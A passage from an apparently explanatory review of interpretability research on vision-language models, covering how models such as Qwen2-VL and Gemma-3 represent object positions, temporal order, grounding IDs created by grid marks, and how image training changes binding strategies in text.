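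One version trained only on producing the right words. The other had an additional loss at layer 11, which compared the model's spatial ID with the correct one by the angle between them. To obtain the model's ID during training, the researchers processed 15 images of the same object in different places together and subtracted the average activation. Accuracy on the photographs of COCO-Spatial developed as follows:

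| Training steps | 0 | 800 | 1,600 | 2,400 | 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 77% | 83% | 84% | 85% | 85% |
| With spatial ID loss | 77% | 83% | 84% | 88% | 91% |

The extra loss helped, but the comparison does not show that spatial IDs are a particularly good training signal. By step 1,600 the loss on words had fallen below 0.01 in both versions, so the control had little left to learn from, while the version with the extra loss still received detailed information about where each object was. A better control would supply the same locations in another form, such as by training the model to predict each object's coordinates.

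### Temporal IDs in video models

Video models have to answer questions about what happened before or after something else. Kang and colleagues repeated their procedure with time in place of space. They reversed the order of the frames instead of mirroring the image. Patching object words between the original and reversed runs again had its effect around the middle layers of LLaVA-Video, though the results were noisier.

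They extracted temporal IDs from synthetic eight-frame videos in which objects appeared at different times. In real videos, adding IDs from later frames to the object words made "after" more likely, and adding IDs from earlier frames made "before" more likely. The IDs for the last frames lay far from the others. They suspect this comes from a bias in the training data, since many video questions can be answered from the final frame alone.

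LLaVA-Video and VideoLLaMA3 have no built-in code for time and receive the video's length and number of frames as text. Temporal IDs still appeared in both models, which is further evidence that a model can construct such an index without copying it from a position code.

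## Whether position information comes from the vision encoder or the language model

The temporal IDs suggest that a language backbone can construct an order index by itself. For a still image, it may not need to, because the vision encoder could supply each object's position. Cui and colleagues conclude that most of the order information comes from the vision encoder, but that the language backbone can rebuild some of it when the encoder's version is missing.

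The experiments covered five models: Qwen2-VL with 2 and 7 billion parameters, Qwen3-VL-8B, Google's Gemma-3-4b and Mistral's Pixtral-12B. Most of the images show three objects of equal size in a row or a column, always in the same places. For a row of coloured squares, the model has to complete a sentence such as "The color of the square to the left of the green square is". The square named in the sentence is always the middle one. Other images contain coloured shapes or pictures of everyday objects. The Qwen and Gemma models answered at least 96% of these questions correctly, but Pixtral answered only 55% to 63% correctly.

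### From rank to colour at the last token

Suppose the first image shows a red, a green and a blue square from left to right, and the question asks for the colour to the left of green. A second image has squares in other colours, and its question asks for the colour to the right of the middle square, which is black. Cui and colleagues copied the last token's residual stream from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. In Qwen2-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, the answer depended on the layer:

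| Layers patched | Answer | What the patch transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | Red | Nothing that changes the answer |
| 20–22 | Blue | "The third object" |
| 23–27 | Black | The colour itself |

The events occur in the same order as in the lookbacks found in text. The other four models went through the same three phases. In Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, the transition occurred in layers 22 to 25 of 36.

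Cui and colleagues describe the transferred content as ordering information. But the objects never change places, so the content could instead be a location, as in the Shapes experiment. It could even be the word "right" from the second question, because the reference square is always in the middle and later layers could still work out which square is to its right.

### Strips of position information

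To find where the order comes from, Cui and colleagues trained linear probes on the image tokens as they enter the language backbone. The probes learned to distinguish the first, second and third places from the object tokens of 90 images, and they were almost always right on 30 new images.

When the researchers applied the same probes to the empty background, the probes surprisingly also labeled tokens above and below the left square "first", and those above and below the other squares "second" and "third". These labels divided the picture into vertical strips, one for each object. Columns of objects produced horizontal strips, and diagonal arrangements produced diagonal ones. The strips also appeared with objects on realistic backgrounds.

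The strips develop differently in different encoders. Gemma's encoder adds a learned position vector to every patch at the input. *Reading Images Like Texts* found that such vectors form distinct rows and columns in LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL-2.5-8B, so tokens in the same column share some position information from the start. At the input layer of Gemma's encoder, a probe gave background tokens in an object's strip an average probability of 0.90 for the correct label, compared with 0.20 for tokens elsewhere. No attention layer has acted at that point, so these early strips can only reflect the image's columns and cannot contain information about the objects.

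Qwen2-VL's encoder uses rotary embeddings, which act only inside attention, instead of such an added vector. A probe at its input layer was right 29% of the time, about chance. The strips formed over the next five to ten layers.

Cui and colleagues also tested whether the encoder represents more than absolute location. They made two layouts of three squares, one shifted left and one shifted right, so that the last square in the left layout was exactly where the first square was in the right layout. A probe trained on one layout did poorly on the other. In Gemma, the probe was right at most 10% of the time, as expected if it had learned absolute locations.

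But a single probe trained on both layouts identified the ranks with about 98% to 100% accuracy in the middle layers of both encoders. Location alone could not produce this result, because the location the layouts shared had a different rank in each. A linear probe could also compute rank from an object's location and a signal for whether the whole row had shifted, so the encoder need not store rank itself.

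A patching experiment showed that the language backbone uses both kinds of information. For example, with five places numbered from left to right, the first image might have red in place 3, green in 4 and blue in 5, and the second might have blue in place 1, green in 2 and red in 3. The question asks for the rightmost colour, which is blue in the first image. The researchers replaced the red and blue strips in the first image with those from the second.

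| Square | Location in the patched tokens | Rank in the patched tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | Third |
| Green | 4 | Second |
| Blue | 1 | First |

A model that relies on absolute location should now answer green, and one that relies on rank should answer red. Both answers received substantial probability, except in Gemma with objects in a column, where the patch did not change the answer. The grid experiment by Assouel and colleagues found mainly relative coding at the last token of the Qwen models. The image tokens evidently contain absolute location too, even if little of it reaches the last token in that task.

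### Patching the squares or the whole strips

The main test of the strips uses two images, one with red, green and blue squares and one with the order reversed. The researchers replace the first image's left strip with the second image's right strip, and the first image's right strip with the second image's left strip. The red square is still at the left of the token grid, but its tokens now come from an image in which it was on the right.

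When asked for the square to the left of green, Qwen2-VL-7B now answered blue, whether the researchers swapped the tokens at the input to the language backbone or the residual streams at any single layer up to about layer 24. Swapping only the tokens covering the two squares did not reliably change the answer at any layer.

The swap leaves the backbone's row and column coordinates and the tokens' positions in the sequence unchanged, so neither can have determined the new answer. The information that did must have been in the encoder's vectors.

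The two patches differ greatly in size. In Qwen2-VL, the image is a 12 by 12 grid of tokens. Each square covers four tokens and each strip is four tokens wide, so swapping two squares replaces 8 of the 144 tokens, while swapping two full strips replaces 96. In Gemma, the strips are no wider than the squares and the two strips together cover 96 of 256 tokens, so the effect does not require replacing most of the image. The paper tests swapping the squares alone and the squares with the background, but not the background alone, which would show how much the background contributes by itself.

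Two models depart from the pattern. In Qwen3-VL-8B, swapping the strips had no effect at the input but did have one from layer 1 onwards. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the model's design, in which features from intermediate encoder layers are also fed into the first layers of the backbone. In Pixtral, the swap worked only in layers 8 to 17 of the backbone. Pixtral's backbone apparently has to construct the order itself, which may be why the model did so badly on these questions.

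### Removing the encoder's order

To find out what the backbone can do alone, Cui and colleagues removed the order of the squares from the visual input. They first replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour that had appeared alone in the middle of an image, then replaced all background tokens with those of an empty image. The colours remained, but nothing from the encoder indicated which square was on the left. The backbone still had the tokens' places in the sequence and their coordinates.

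Accuracy fell sharply in most cases. The table gives it in per cent, before and after the removal:

| Model | Squares | Shapes | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100 → 60 | 100 → 62 | 100 → 43 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100 → 62 | 100 → 51 | 96 → 19 |
| Gemma-3-4b | 98 → 57 | 99 → 64 | 99 → 54 |
| Pixtral-12B | 55 → 41 | 55 → 78 | 63 → 42 |

The paper compares these figures with a chance level of 33% because there are three objects. But the question already names the middle object, so a model that guessed between the other two would be right half the time. Many of the remaining scores are close to 50%, so accuracy alone is weak evidence that the backbone rebuilds the order.

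Patching provides better evidence. The researchers used only questions the model still answered correctly and swapped the tokens of the squares without their strips. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the answer now switched when they did this in layers 11 to 20. The squares' tokens had no order information when they entered the backbone, so the backbone must have added it, and put enough of it on the objects' own tokens for a small patch to work. When the researchers repeated the test with shifted layouts, the answer almost always followed rank rather than absolute location.

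The experiment shows an ability that the model may seldom need. Salazar and colleagues found that blocking all attention from the last token to the image hardly reduced Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy, even though the model normally reads an object's identity from the image tokens. The model could get the same information through the words of the question. They conclude that such interventions can reveal what a model could do rather than what it normally does. Cui and colleagues likewise describe the backbone's order as a backup. In ordinary runs, swapping only the squares in the same layers did not reliably change the answer, so the backup seems to have little influence while the encoder's order is present.

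### Mirroring only the position code

In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the vision encoder's role using photographs. They gave each patch in the encoder the column number it would have had in a mirror image, but left the pixels unchanged. They then compared the model's answers to left-or-right questions with its answers for a photograph they had actually flipped.

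The answers agreed on 84.3% to 93.2% of questions in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3-2B. When the researchers instead mirrored the position numbers in the language backbone, at most 2.8% of the answers changed. This is consistent with the strip swaps, which changed the answer without changing the backbone's coordinates. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) offers the possible explanation that image-token vectors are so large that they can overshadow the backbone's position signals.

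Because there are only two possible answers, a change that merely confuses the model can also produce the "mirrored" one. Shifting the column numbers by half the image's width reversed most answers too. Cui, Yang and colleagues therefore examined random rearrangements of the columns. Rearrangements that swapped the order of the two objects reversed 18.9 to 31.0 percentage points more answers than those that did not, so order has an effect beyond the general disturbance. The test of the backbone's coordinates is weak in Qwen2.5-VL because mirroring them changes the rotary angles only slightly.

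When Cui, Yang and colleagues removed the vision encoder's horizontal position code, accuracy on left-or-right questions fell to near chance. The language model's backup position information therefore helped little on these photographs.

### Are the IDs on the objects or spread across the image?

Assouel and colleagues concluded from their key swaps that position IDs are local to the patches covering each object. Cui and colleagues found that patching those tokens was not enough. Both groups worked with Qwen2-VL-7B, so a difference between models can't fully explain the conflicting results.

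Assouel and colleagues used a stronger intervention than Cui and colleagues. Cui and colleagues inserted activations from a real image, so the position information on an object changed by a realistic amount. Assouel and colleagues added twice the average difference between two IDs. Adding the difference once would have exchanged the IDs exactly, so adding it twice moved each object's keys past the other object's ID by the full distance between the two. If the object and its background both contribute position information, a realistic change to the object could be too small to outweigh the unchanged background, while an exaggerated change could be large enough.

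The two studies also intervened at different points in the model. Cui and colleagues patched the residual stream at one layer, so in later layers the patched object tokens could recover their original position by attending to the background tokens before them. Assouel and colleagues edited the keys in the layers where the feature retrieval heads use them, which leaves less opportunity for this recovery. Their edit changed only the keys, where position would help direct attention, whereas a residual-stream patch changes everything that later layers compute from the token.

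The questions were different too. When asked for the colour of a neighbour rather than that of a named shape, the model also had to find the object on the requested side. Information in the background may matter more for finding that object than for reading its colour.

Both results can therefore be right if "local" means that the object's tokens contain a usable position ID, even if other tokens contain it too. The order that the backbone builds in layers 11 to 20 is local in this sense, and so is at least part of what the key swaps changed. To settle this, an experimenter could edit the keys with a factor of 1, first on the objects alone and then on whole strips, using the same question and images both times.

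Other experiments found that useful information spreads beyond the object, as the margin in the Shapes experiment suggested. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) patched the vision encoders of three models that read scatter plots. At the first layer, replacing only the tokens that contained data points always transferred the answer. In deeper layers this worked less often, and replacing the whole layer worked better than replacing either the data-point tokens or all the others. *Where To Look?* (2026) tested 100 image-and-text pairs in CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions, and found a correlation of only 0.062 between a token's effect on the match and its overlap with the object described.

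### Amplifying the order on photographs

If the encoder's order information matters in ordinary photographs, strengthening it might correct some errors. Cui and colleagues tested this on COCO-Spatial, with questions such as whether a dog is to the left or right of a newspaper. They asked each question twice, with the options in both orders, and counted an item as correct only if both answers were right, so guessing would score 25%. Qwen2-VL-2B got 60% of the 440 items right and Gemma-3-4b got 53%.

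For each image token t, they added the direction that a position probe had learned, multiplied by a strength α between 1 and 15:

new token = old token + α · probe direction

They did this for all tokens and all the probe's directions, so they did not need to know where the objects were. With the best α for each item, this corrected 54.5% of the failures in Qwen2-VL-2B and 40.2% in Gemma, compared with 13.1% and 9.6% for random directions.

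Choosing the strength α separately for each item requires knowing the right answer and allows up to 15 attempts to correct each failure. Cui and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound. They also report results for fixed strengths and for a stricter test, in which they chose the strength using some failures and measured its effect on others. The table shows the share of failures corrected, with the result for random directions in brackets. The last row combines their separate results for horizontal and vertical questions.

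| How they chose the strength | Qwen2-VL-2B | Gemma-3-4b |
|---|---|---|
| Best for each item | 54.5% (13.1%) | 40.2% (9.6%) |
| One strength, same failures | 42.6% (13.1%) | 26.8% (7.7%) |
| One strength, separate failures | 35% (17%) | 24% (11%) |

The probe directions still outperform random directions under the stricter test, but by much less, and the last row includes only 52 failures for Qwen and 62 for Gemma. For Gemma's horizontal questions, the probe directions corrected 9 of 41 failures and random directions corrected 7.

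The change that corrects failures can also make correct answers wrong. When the researchers applied it at a strength of 6 to all 440 items, Qwen's accuracy rose from 60.0% to 70.9%. Gemma's rose only from 52.7% to 53.6%, because 18.5% of its correct answers became wrong. The paper's headline accuracies of 82% and 72% hold only if no correct answer is lost. The evidence that amplification improves a model is therefore reasonable for Qwen2-VL-2B but weak for Gemma.

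The effect of the added vectors is less clear than the word "amplify" suggests. The paper's formula, as written, adds the same vectors to every image token, whether it is on the left or the right, so the differences between tokens at the input don't change. If the formula is complete, the benefit must come from how later layers respond to a uniform shift, not from a larger contrast between left and right.

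The transfer tests raise the same question. In Qwen2-VL-2B, a probe trained on horizontal relations corrected 33.3% of the vertical failures, compared with 35.2% for a vertical probe and 1.9% for random directions. Cui and colleagues see this as evidence of a shared code for "first" and "second" that applies to both rows and columns. But the horizontal probe classified the objects in vertical pairs with only 60% accuracy, where chance is 50%. If a shared code were strong enough to correct the answers, the probe should have classified the objects more accurately. The probe directions might instead make the model rely more on position in general, without indicating which object comes first.

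The probe directions also corrected errors on "on" versus "under" and "in front of" versus "behind" questions. At a fixed strength, they corrected 76.4% of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors on front-and-behind questions, compared with 27.3% for random directions. A code for order along a row would not obviously help with depth, so this too may point to a more general effect.

### What encoders preserve about objects

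Position is only part of what a model needs to bind features. It also helps if the encoder represents which patches belong to the same object. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, looked for this information with a probe that takes the vectors x and y of two patches and computes a score from their product:

score = xᵀWy + b

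A high score means that the patches probably belong to one object. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The probe reached 90.2% accuracy on DINOv2-Large, an encoder trained on images without labels, and 82.9% on CLIP. It reached only 76.3% on an encoder trained to fill in missing parts of images, so the result depends on training and not just on architecture.

Li and colleagues also showed DINOv2 a picture of two identical red cars and a third car of a different make. The middle layers distinguished the individual cars, while later layers increasingly grouped them as cars. Patch position also became harder to decode in the deeper layers. Li and colleagues suggest that the encoder first uses location to separate similar objects and later discards that information.

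Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the same signal depends partly on distance. The probe was less likely to classify two patches of one object as belonging together the further apart they were, even among objects of similar size. It also did worse, by 12 to 13 percentage points, at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. An ID for each individual object should not depend so much on distance or class, so the signal is better described as a tendency to group nearby and similar patches.

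These probes concern which patches form an object, not whether the object's colour is bound to its shape. Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, tested this colour-shape binding in SigLIP, the type of encoder that Gemma-3 uses. Their probe had to name the colour and shape of a small target among 10 to 50 other objects. It succeeded only if it was also right about a second image in which the target had swapped its colour or shape with another object.

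A probe that learned which patches to focus on succeeded on 93.5% of these pairs. Probes given a single vector for the whole image succeeded on at most 3.5%, close to the chance level of 2.8%. The patch tokens therefore preserve which colour goes with which shape, but summarising the image in one vector loses most of that information. The vision-language models discussed here pass many image tokens to their backbones, so they can avoid this loss.

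The information was harder to recover from photographs. Michalkiewicz and colleagues tested whether probes could identify the colours of two objects of the same kind, such as the upper and the lower of two animals. The selective probe got both colours right in 17% of cases, and the whole-image probes did so in about 4%. Even a probe that received only the patches of the correct object reached only 33%, so finding the right object is not the only difficulty.

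## Identifiers created by lines and symbols drawn on the image

The model produces the indices described so far when it processes an unmarked image. A user can also draw labels on the image, for example by dividing it into numbered rows. Two papers from Sharif University of Technology report that such marks help models count and describe objects. The second paper proposes that the marks create identifiers inside the model.

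### Three lines and an instruction

In *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) drew three evenly spaced horizontal lines across each image, numbered the four rows from top to bottom, and told the model to scan the image "sequentially based on horizontal lines". They wanted models to examine crowded scenes part by part, as people tend to do. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) has a similar aim and trains models to point to objects in writing.

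They tested four models on four tasks. In visual search, the model had to decide whether there was a green L among red Ls and green Ts. The other tasks were to count objects, to list every object's colour and shape, and to choose the correct spatial relation between two objects. The table shows average results on flat synthetic images, without and with the lines and instruction. Search used 400 images, counting 600 and spatial relations 200.

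| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual search (0 to 1) | 0.48 → 0.73 | 0.34 → 0.66 | 0.00 → 0.02 | 0.30 → 0.40 |
| Counting (% correct) | 12.0 → 38.8 | 8.5 → 10.7 | 6.3 → 19.1 | 5.8 → 40.8 |
| Description (error points, lower is better) | 1.94 → 1.62 | 3.01 → 2.20 | 3.65 → 4.39 | 8.12 → 7.39 |
| Spatial relations (% correct) | 43.0 → 52.5 | 34.2 → 36.3 | 29.5 → 27.5 | 48.5 → 50.0 |

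The method did not always help. Llama 4's descriptions worsened on both flat and three-dimensional scenes, and GPT-4o's descriptions of three-dimensional scenes hardly changed. On photographs, Qwen's accuracy fell from 18.9% to 17.3% on counting and from 80.1% to 77.0% on spatial relations, while the other three models improved on both tasks.

Qwen's large gain in counting also has an odd pattern. With the lines, Qwen counted correctly in 45%, 59% and 77% of the flat images with 12, 16 and 20 objects, but in only 41%, 13% and 10% of those with 10, 14 and 18. Since 12, 16 and 20 are multiples of four, the model may often have treated all four rows as having the same number of objects. It could then reach the right total without counting any row correctly.

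The row numbers mattered more for counting than for visual search. In a separate comparison with GPT-4o, lines and numbers together raised counting accuracy from 16.9% to 31.6%, but lines alone raised it to only 19.1%. In visual search, lines alone produced almost the full gain.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Diagnosing the Reference Gap* that the original method changes both the image and the prompt. They changed only the image and tested five newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mini, on 200 scenes per task. Numbering every shape raised counting accuracy by 6 to 17.5 percentage points, but grid lines often made no difference or made results worse. *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (2026) also found that grid lines alone gave its three strongest models only 0.2 to 2.6 more points on 500 puzzles, and attributes the larger gains to coordinate labels. For most of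 these tasks, a mark helps mainly when it gives the model a name for an object or place.

### A marked image and its prompt

Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Grounding IDs*, looked inside vision-language models, mainly Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for the cause of such gains. They propose that lines and symbols lead the model to form a Grounding ID for each row, a hidden vector that the row's objects share with its symbol and the text about it.

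A typical image in their experiments contains 15 different objects, drawn from seven shapes and five colours. Three horizontal lines divide it into four rows, and the symbols &, #, @ and $ on the left label the rows. Unlike numbers, these symbols have no natural order.

The model is prompted to identify every object by colour and shape and to scan the image row by row. The prompt specifies exactly four rows and lists the permitted shapes and colours. If the same object occurs more than once in a row, the model must repeat its label. The answer must have one line per row, each beginning with the word "Row" and the row's symbol. In one example, the line for row & lists a purple moon, a purple star and a blue moon.

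For comparison, the model receives the same scene without marks and a prompt for a single list. The two conditions therefore differ in the image, the instructions and the answer format.

### Alignment within a row

To measure alignment, Hasani and colleagues assigned each image token to a row by its position in the image, and each word in the answer to the row of the object it named. For every pair of rows, they calculated how much attention went from one to the other. They used the strongest attention head for each token and averaged over 100 images and layers 22 to 27.

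Without marks, an average of 34% of the attention from words already went to the matching row of the image, compared with 25% if attention were spread evenly across rows. Adding marks had a modest effect, raising this share to about 38% and also increasing attention between image tokens in the same row. InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B showed the same tendency.

A second measure compares the image tokens' vectors:

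grouping score = mean similarity within rows − mean similarity between rows

The marks consistently raised this score, but it reached only about 0.025, on a scale where identical vectors have a similarity of 1.

Hasani and colleagues also used the logit lens, which converts a vector inside the model into scores for words, to see which of the four symbols scored highest at each image token. In marked images, a row's symbol tended to score highest at tokens all along that row. This pattern was strongest in the top row, while at many tokens in the second row the top row's symbol still scored highest. Unmarked images showed no such pattern.

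Vision-language models tend to represent images and text in separate regions of their activation space, a separation called the modality gap. Hasani and colleagues measured the similarity between the image tokens of each correctly named object and the words that named it. Marks drawn on the image increased this similarity, especially in the last few layers, and the similarity between a drawn symbol and the same symbol in the text was higher still. But they compared only matching pairs, and if the marks made all image tokens more similar to all words, the gap would shrink in the same way even if binding did not improve.

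### Moving an object away from its symbol

The causal test uses 100 simpler scenes, each with one symbol and one object per row. The four objects in a scene all differ in colour and shape, and the symbols appear in a random order each time.

Suppose a source scene has a green square in row @ and a red circle in row &. The experimenters copy the square's activations over the object in row & of a target scene, and the circle's over the object in row @. The patch covers each object and a one-token margin around it, but leaves the drawn symbols and the text unchanged. They then ask about the object in row @. The red circle's activations are now beside the @, but the green square's activations came from a row marked @.

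Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "green square", following the object's original symbol, in 98% of such cases, and named the object now beside the symbol in 2%. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers followed the original symbol in 93% of questions about shape and 73% of questions about colour. For InternVL3.5-8B, the figures were 75% for shape and 82% for colour. Random guessing would give 25% for shape and 12.5% for colour.

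The design also tests whether the model stores an object's features on the symbol's tokens. The target scene's original object in row @ differed from the green square in both colour and shape, so if the model had stored the features there, it would have named that object instead.

In another control, the target scene contained four different symbols (+, ×, % and !), but the question still named a symbol from the source. The prompt allowed the answer "none", and Hasani and colleagues counted only cases in which the model had correctly given that answer before the patch. After the patch, the model named the object that had come from the requested symbol's row in 86% of those cases. Because the target image did not contain that symbol, the object's tokens must have carried enough information to identify it.

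They also calculated two mean-difference vectors for each pair of symbols, one between the image tokens of the two symbols and one between the tokens of the objects beside them. The cosine similarity between a symbol vector and an object vector was 0.47 to 0.49 when both came from the same pair of symbols. It averaged 0.24 when the pairs shared one symbol and was close to zero when they shared none. One would expect this pattern if each object's tokens contained a partial copy of the vector for the neighbouring symbol.

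The swap shows that an object's tokens carry a link to a symbol, but because it used only one object per row, it does not show that several objects in a row share an identifier. The evidence for sharing is correlational and comes from the attention, similarity and logit-lens measurements.

### Fewer invented objects, with exceptions

Hasani and colleagues tested the marks and the row-by-row prompt separately by having the model describe synthetic scenes. These results are for 100 scenes with 20 objects each. Precision is the share of listed objects that were in the image, and recall is the share of objects in the image that the model listed.

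| Condition | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Plain image, plain prompt | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Plain image, row-by-row prompt | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Marked image, plain prompt | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Marked image, row-by-row prompt | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Almost all of the gain is in precision. Judging from the averages, the model listed roughly 50 objects per image in the plain condition but only about 15 with both changes. It found only slightly more of the real objects. Asking for four separate rows may help partly because it gives the list a natural end.

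The type of label made little difference. Symbols with lines reached 0.58 on a score that combines precision and recall, numbers with lines 0.57 and letters with lines 0.55, so the labels don't seem to need a familiar order. Placing the numbers at the right end of the rows lowered the score to 0.46. The causal mask might explain this, because the language backbone processes each row from left to right and cannot copy a later label onto earlier objects.

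For photographs from COCO, the researchers used a grid instead of rows. On 200 images, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 59% to 39% in LLaVA-1.5, from 40% to 28.5% in Qwen2.5-VL, and from 49.5% to 40% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 29% to 28.5% in GPT-4o. In InternVL3.5-8B, tested on 500 images, fewer captions mentioned an absent object, but the share of mentioned objects that were absent rose from 6.1% to 8.1%.

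The grid had mixed effects on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a particular object is in an image. LLaVA-1.5 improved slightly, but Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell by about four points on each of the three question sets. With the grid, models missed objects that crossed its lines or filled several cells, so dividing an image can make a large object harder to recognise as a single object.

### A new identifier or a better use of location

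The swap results are hard to explain with an existing location index alone. Suppose the green square's tokens carried only "top row", and the model answered by finding the row labeled @ in the target image. The patch should then work reliably only if @ labels the same row in both scenes. With independent random orders, this happens in a quarter of pairs, far too few to explain a success rate of 98%. The control with new symbols is also hard to explain this way, because the requested symbol has no location in the target image.

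The marks therefore add information to an object's tokens that an unmarked image could not supply. Feng and Steinhardt's binding IDs do not depend on the names they link, whereas a Grounding ID depends on the symbol beside the object, though not on the object's colour or shape. It works more like an extra attribute, such as "in the @ row". Retrieving an object by this attribute resembles the lexical mechanism that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in text, in which the model selects the group that contains the word in the question.

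Marks may improve descriptions for reasons other than this tag. Even without marks, Qwen's attention moved through the image from top to bottom and left to right as it listed objects, and the marks made this order clearer. A symbol could also direct the model to a row through position IDs, since Cui and colleagues found position information both on objects and in the background.

Labels can also help by giving a model a way to refer to shapes in the text it writes. In tests by Chen and colleagues, only 15.5% of GPT-5.4 mini's counting answers on plain images referred systematically to the shapes. When every shape had a number, 86% of the answers referred to those numbers. A written list of these numbers records which shapes the model has already counted, whatever identifiers it uses internally.

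Two sets of mean-difference vectors could separate the symbol from the location. For the first set, an experimenter would average the activations of objects beside each symbol over all rows, which cancels out location. The second set would average the activations of objects in each row over all symbols, which cancels out the symbol. The experimenter could then remove one set at a time while the model described a marked image with many objects. If removing the symbol vectors lowered precision towards its level on unmarked images, the new tag would explain the gain. If only removing the row vectors did so, the marks would mainly be helping the model use a location index it already had.

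## How training on images changes binding in a language model

Most experiments described so far examined finished models. *Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) studied how training on images changes the way a language model binds words in text.

They began with three generations of Qwen models and compared each language model with its vision-language counterpart. All the models received only text. In the easier task, a model read a list of up to 400 people and their cities and had to say where one of them lived. In the harder task, another list paired each person with a food, and the question asked for the city of the person who liked, for example, oranges. The table shows the average accuracy that Buzeta and colleagues report, in per cent, for the language model and then the vision-language model:

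| Generation | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 93.5 → 95.2 | 30.6 → 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 96.6 → 97.7 | 34.5 → 39.9 |
| Qwen3 | 99.0 → 99.2 | 48.2 → 63.5 |

The paper reports a clear advantage for vision-language models on the harder task, but the gain is substantial only in Qwen3. Qwen2's gain of 0.2 points is far smaller than its standard error of about 1.5. The models in each pair may also differ in other ways, such as the text and instructions used in later training. Buzeta and colleagues therefore tried to reproduce the effect in a small model whose training they controlled.

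### A small model and a list of coloured shapes

The small model was a 12-layer transformer. Its task uses two lists. The first might contain a red circle, a green triangle and a blue star. The second assigns an item to each shape, in a different order: C to the star, A to the circle and B to the triangle. If the question is "green", the model has to get from the colour to its shape, the triangle, and from the shape to its item, B.

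Training had four main stages:

1. The model learned the task in text, with two to eight objects per list.
2. Images replaced the first list, while the second list and the question remained text. A frozen vision encoder turned the images into tokens.
3. The model trained on a mixture of 20% image tasks and 80% text tasks.
4. It trained on text alone again, with 216 colours and 216 shapes instead of the 8 colours and 13 shapes used with images.

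Buzeta and colleagues then tested the model on text lists of up to 32 objects. After the first training stage, it was always right on lists of up to eight objects but averaged 37.2% on longer ones. After all four stages, it averaged 69.5% on the longer lists. They state that no training example had more than eight objects. An appendix mentions a "context capacity" of up to 32 items in the first stage, which presumably refers to the number of different item labels.

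### A place in the list or a colour

The model could solve this task in two ways. The positional strategy links the colour to the item through the pair's place in the first list:

1. The word "green" in the question attends to "green" in the first list and copies its place, "second pair".
2. The word "triangle" in the second list attends to "triangle" in the first and copies the same place. Item B, which comes next, copies it from there.
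3. The last token gets "second pair" from the question and finds the item with the same place.

No token needs to hold both "green" and "triangle". The symbolic strategy links them by content:

1. The word "triangle" in the first list copies "green" from the word before it.
2. The word "triangle" in the second list copies "green" from the first list, and item B copies it from there.
3. The last token gets "green" from the question and finds the item that holds "green".

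In a variant, the question's colour retrieves the shape, and the last token uses "triangle" instead of "green" to find the item. Both versions correspond to what Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the lexical mechanism. They should work on lists of any length, because "green" still matches "green" in a list of 30 objects. The positional strategy needs a usable representation of "the twentieth pair", which a model trained on lists of eight never had to learn.

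To tell the strategies apart, Buzeta and colleagues used the patching method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. Suppose the question about the original lists is "blue", so the correct answer is C. A second text begins with the green triangle, assigns it a new item, D, and asks about "green". After a patch at the last token from the second run into the first, the answer shows what the activation carried:

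| What the patch transfers | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|
| "The first pair" (positional) | A, the circle's item |
| "Green" or "triangle" (symbolic) | B, the triangle's item |
| The finished answer | D |
| Nothing that matters | C |

The experimenter repeats this at every layer. The first layer where the patch changes the answer is the most informative, because later activations may already contain the answer.

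Buzeta and colleagues trained four text-only models from different random seeds, and all four used the positional strategy. From each, they trained three further models with different vision encoders. One of these 12 runs failed to converge, and the other 11 produced models that mainly used the symbolic strategy on text.

### The binding signature

If a model uses the symbolic strategy and copies "green" to "triangle", a linear probe should be able to decode the colour from the activation at "triangle". Buzeta and colleagues call a marked rise in this decodability the binding signature. More generally, the term means that an attribute becomes decodable at the token of the entity it belongs to.

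A probe at the shape words of the first list identified the paired colour about 1% of the time in one text-only model, but about 95% of the time from the second layer onwards in an image-trained model from the same seed. Two layers later, the colour was also readable at the matching shape in the second list, and in later layers at the item and the last token. In the text-only model, the pair's position was readable instead at the corresponding words in the question and the second list.

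To test whether the models used this information, Buzeta and colleagues blocked attention between particular tokens and measured the drop in accuracy. Blocking attention from the shapes in the first list to their colours lowered accuracy by at most 11 percentage points in the text-only models, but by 86 to 95 points in the 11 image-trained models. The image-trained models therefore needed the colour information on the shape's token to answer correctly.

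### Why images might break the positional shortcut

In the text-only stage, the first pair always occupies the first two tokens, the second pair the next two, and so on. A model can learn these few positions and use them as labels. Buzeta and colleagues call this a shortcut because it depends on a regularity in the training lists.

They suggest that images remove this regularity. Two of the encoders turn an image into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 tokens, and a green triangle can appear anywhere in the grid, so the position of its tokens varies between examples. Vision encoders also tend to represent a shape similarly wherever it appears, a property called translation invariance. Associating objects with fixed token positions doesn't help the model here, but it can still match colours and shapes. Once it has learned to match content, it keeps doing so when it is given text again.

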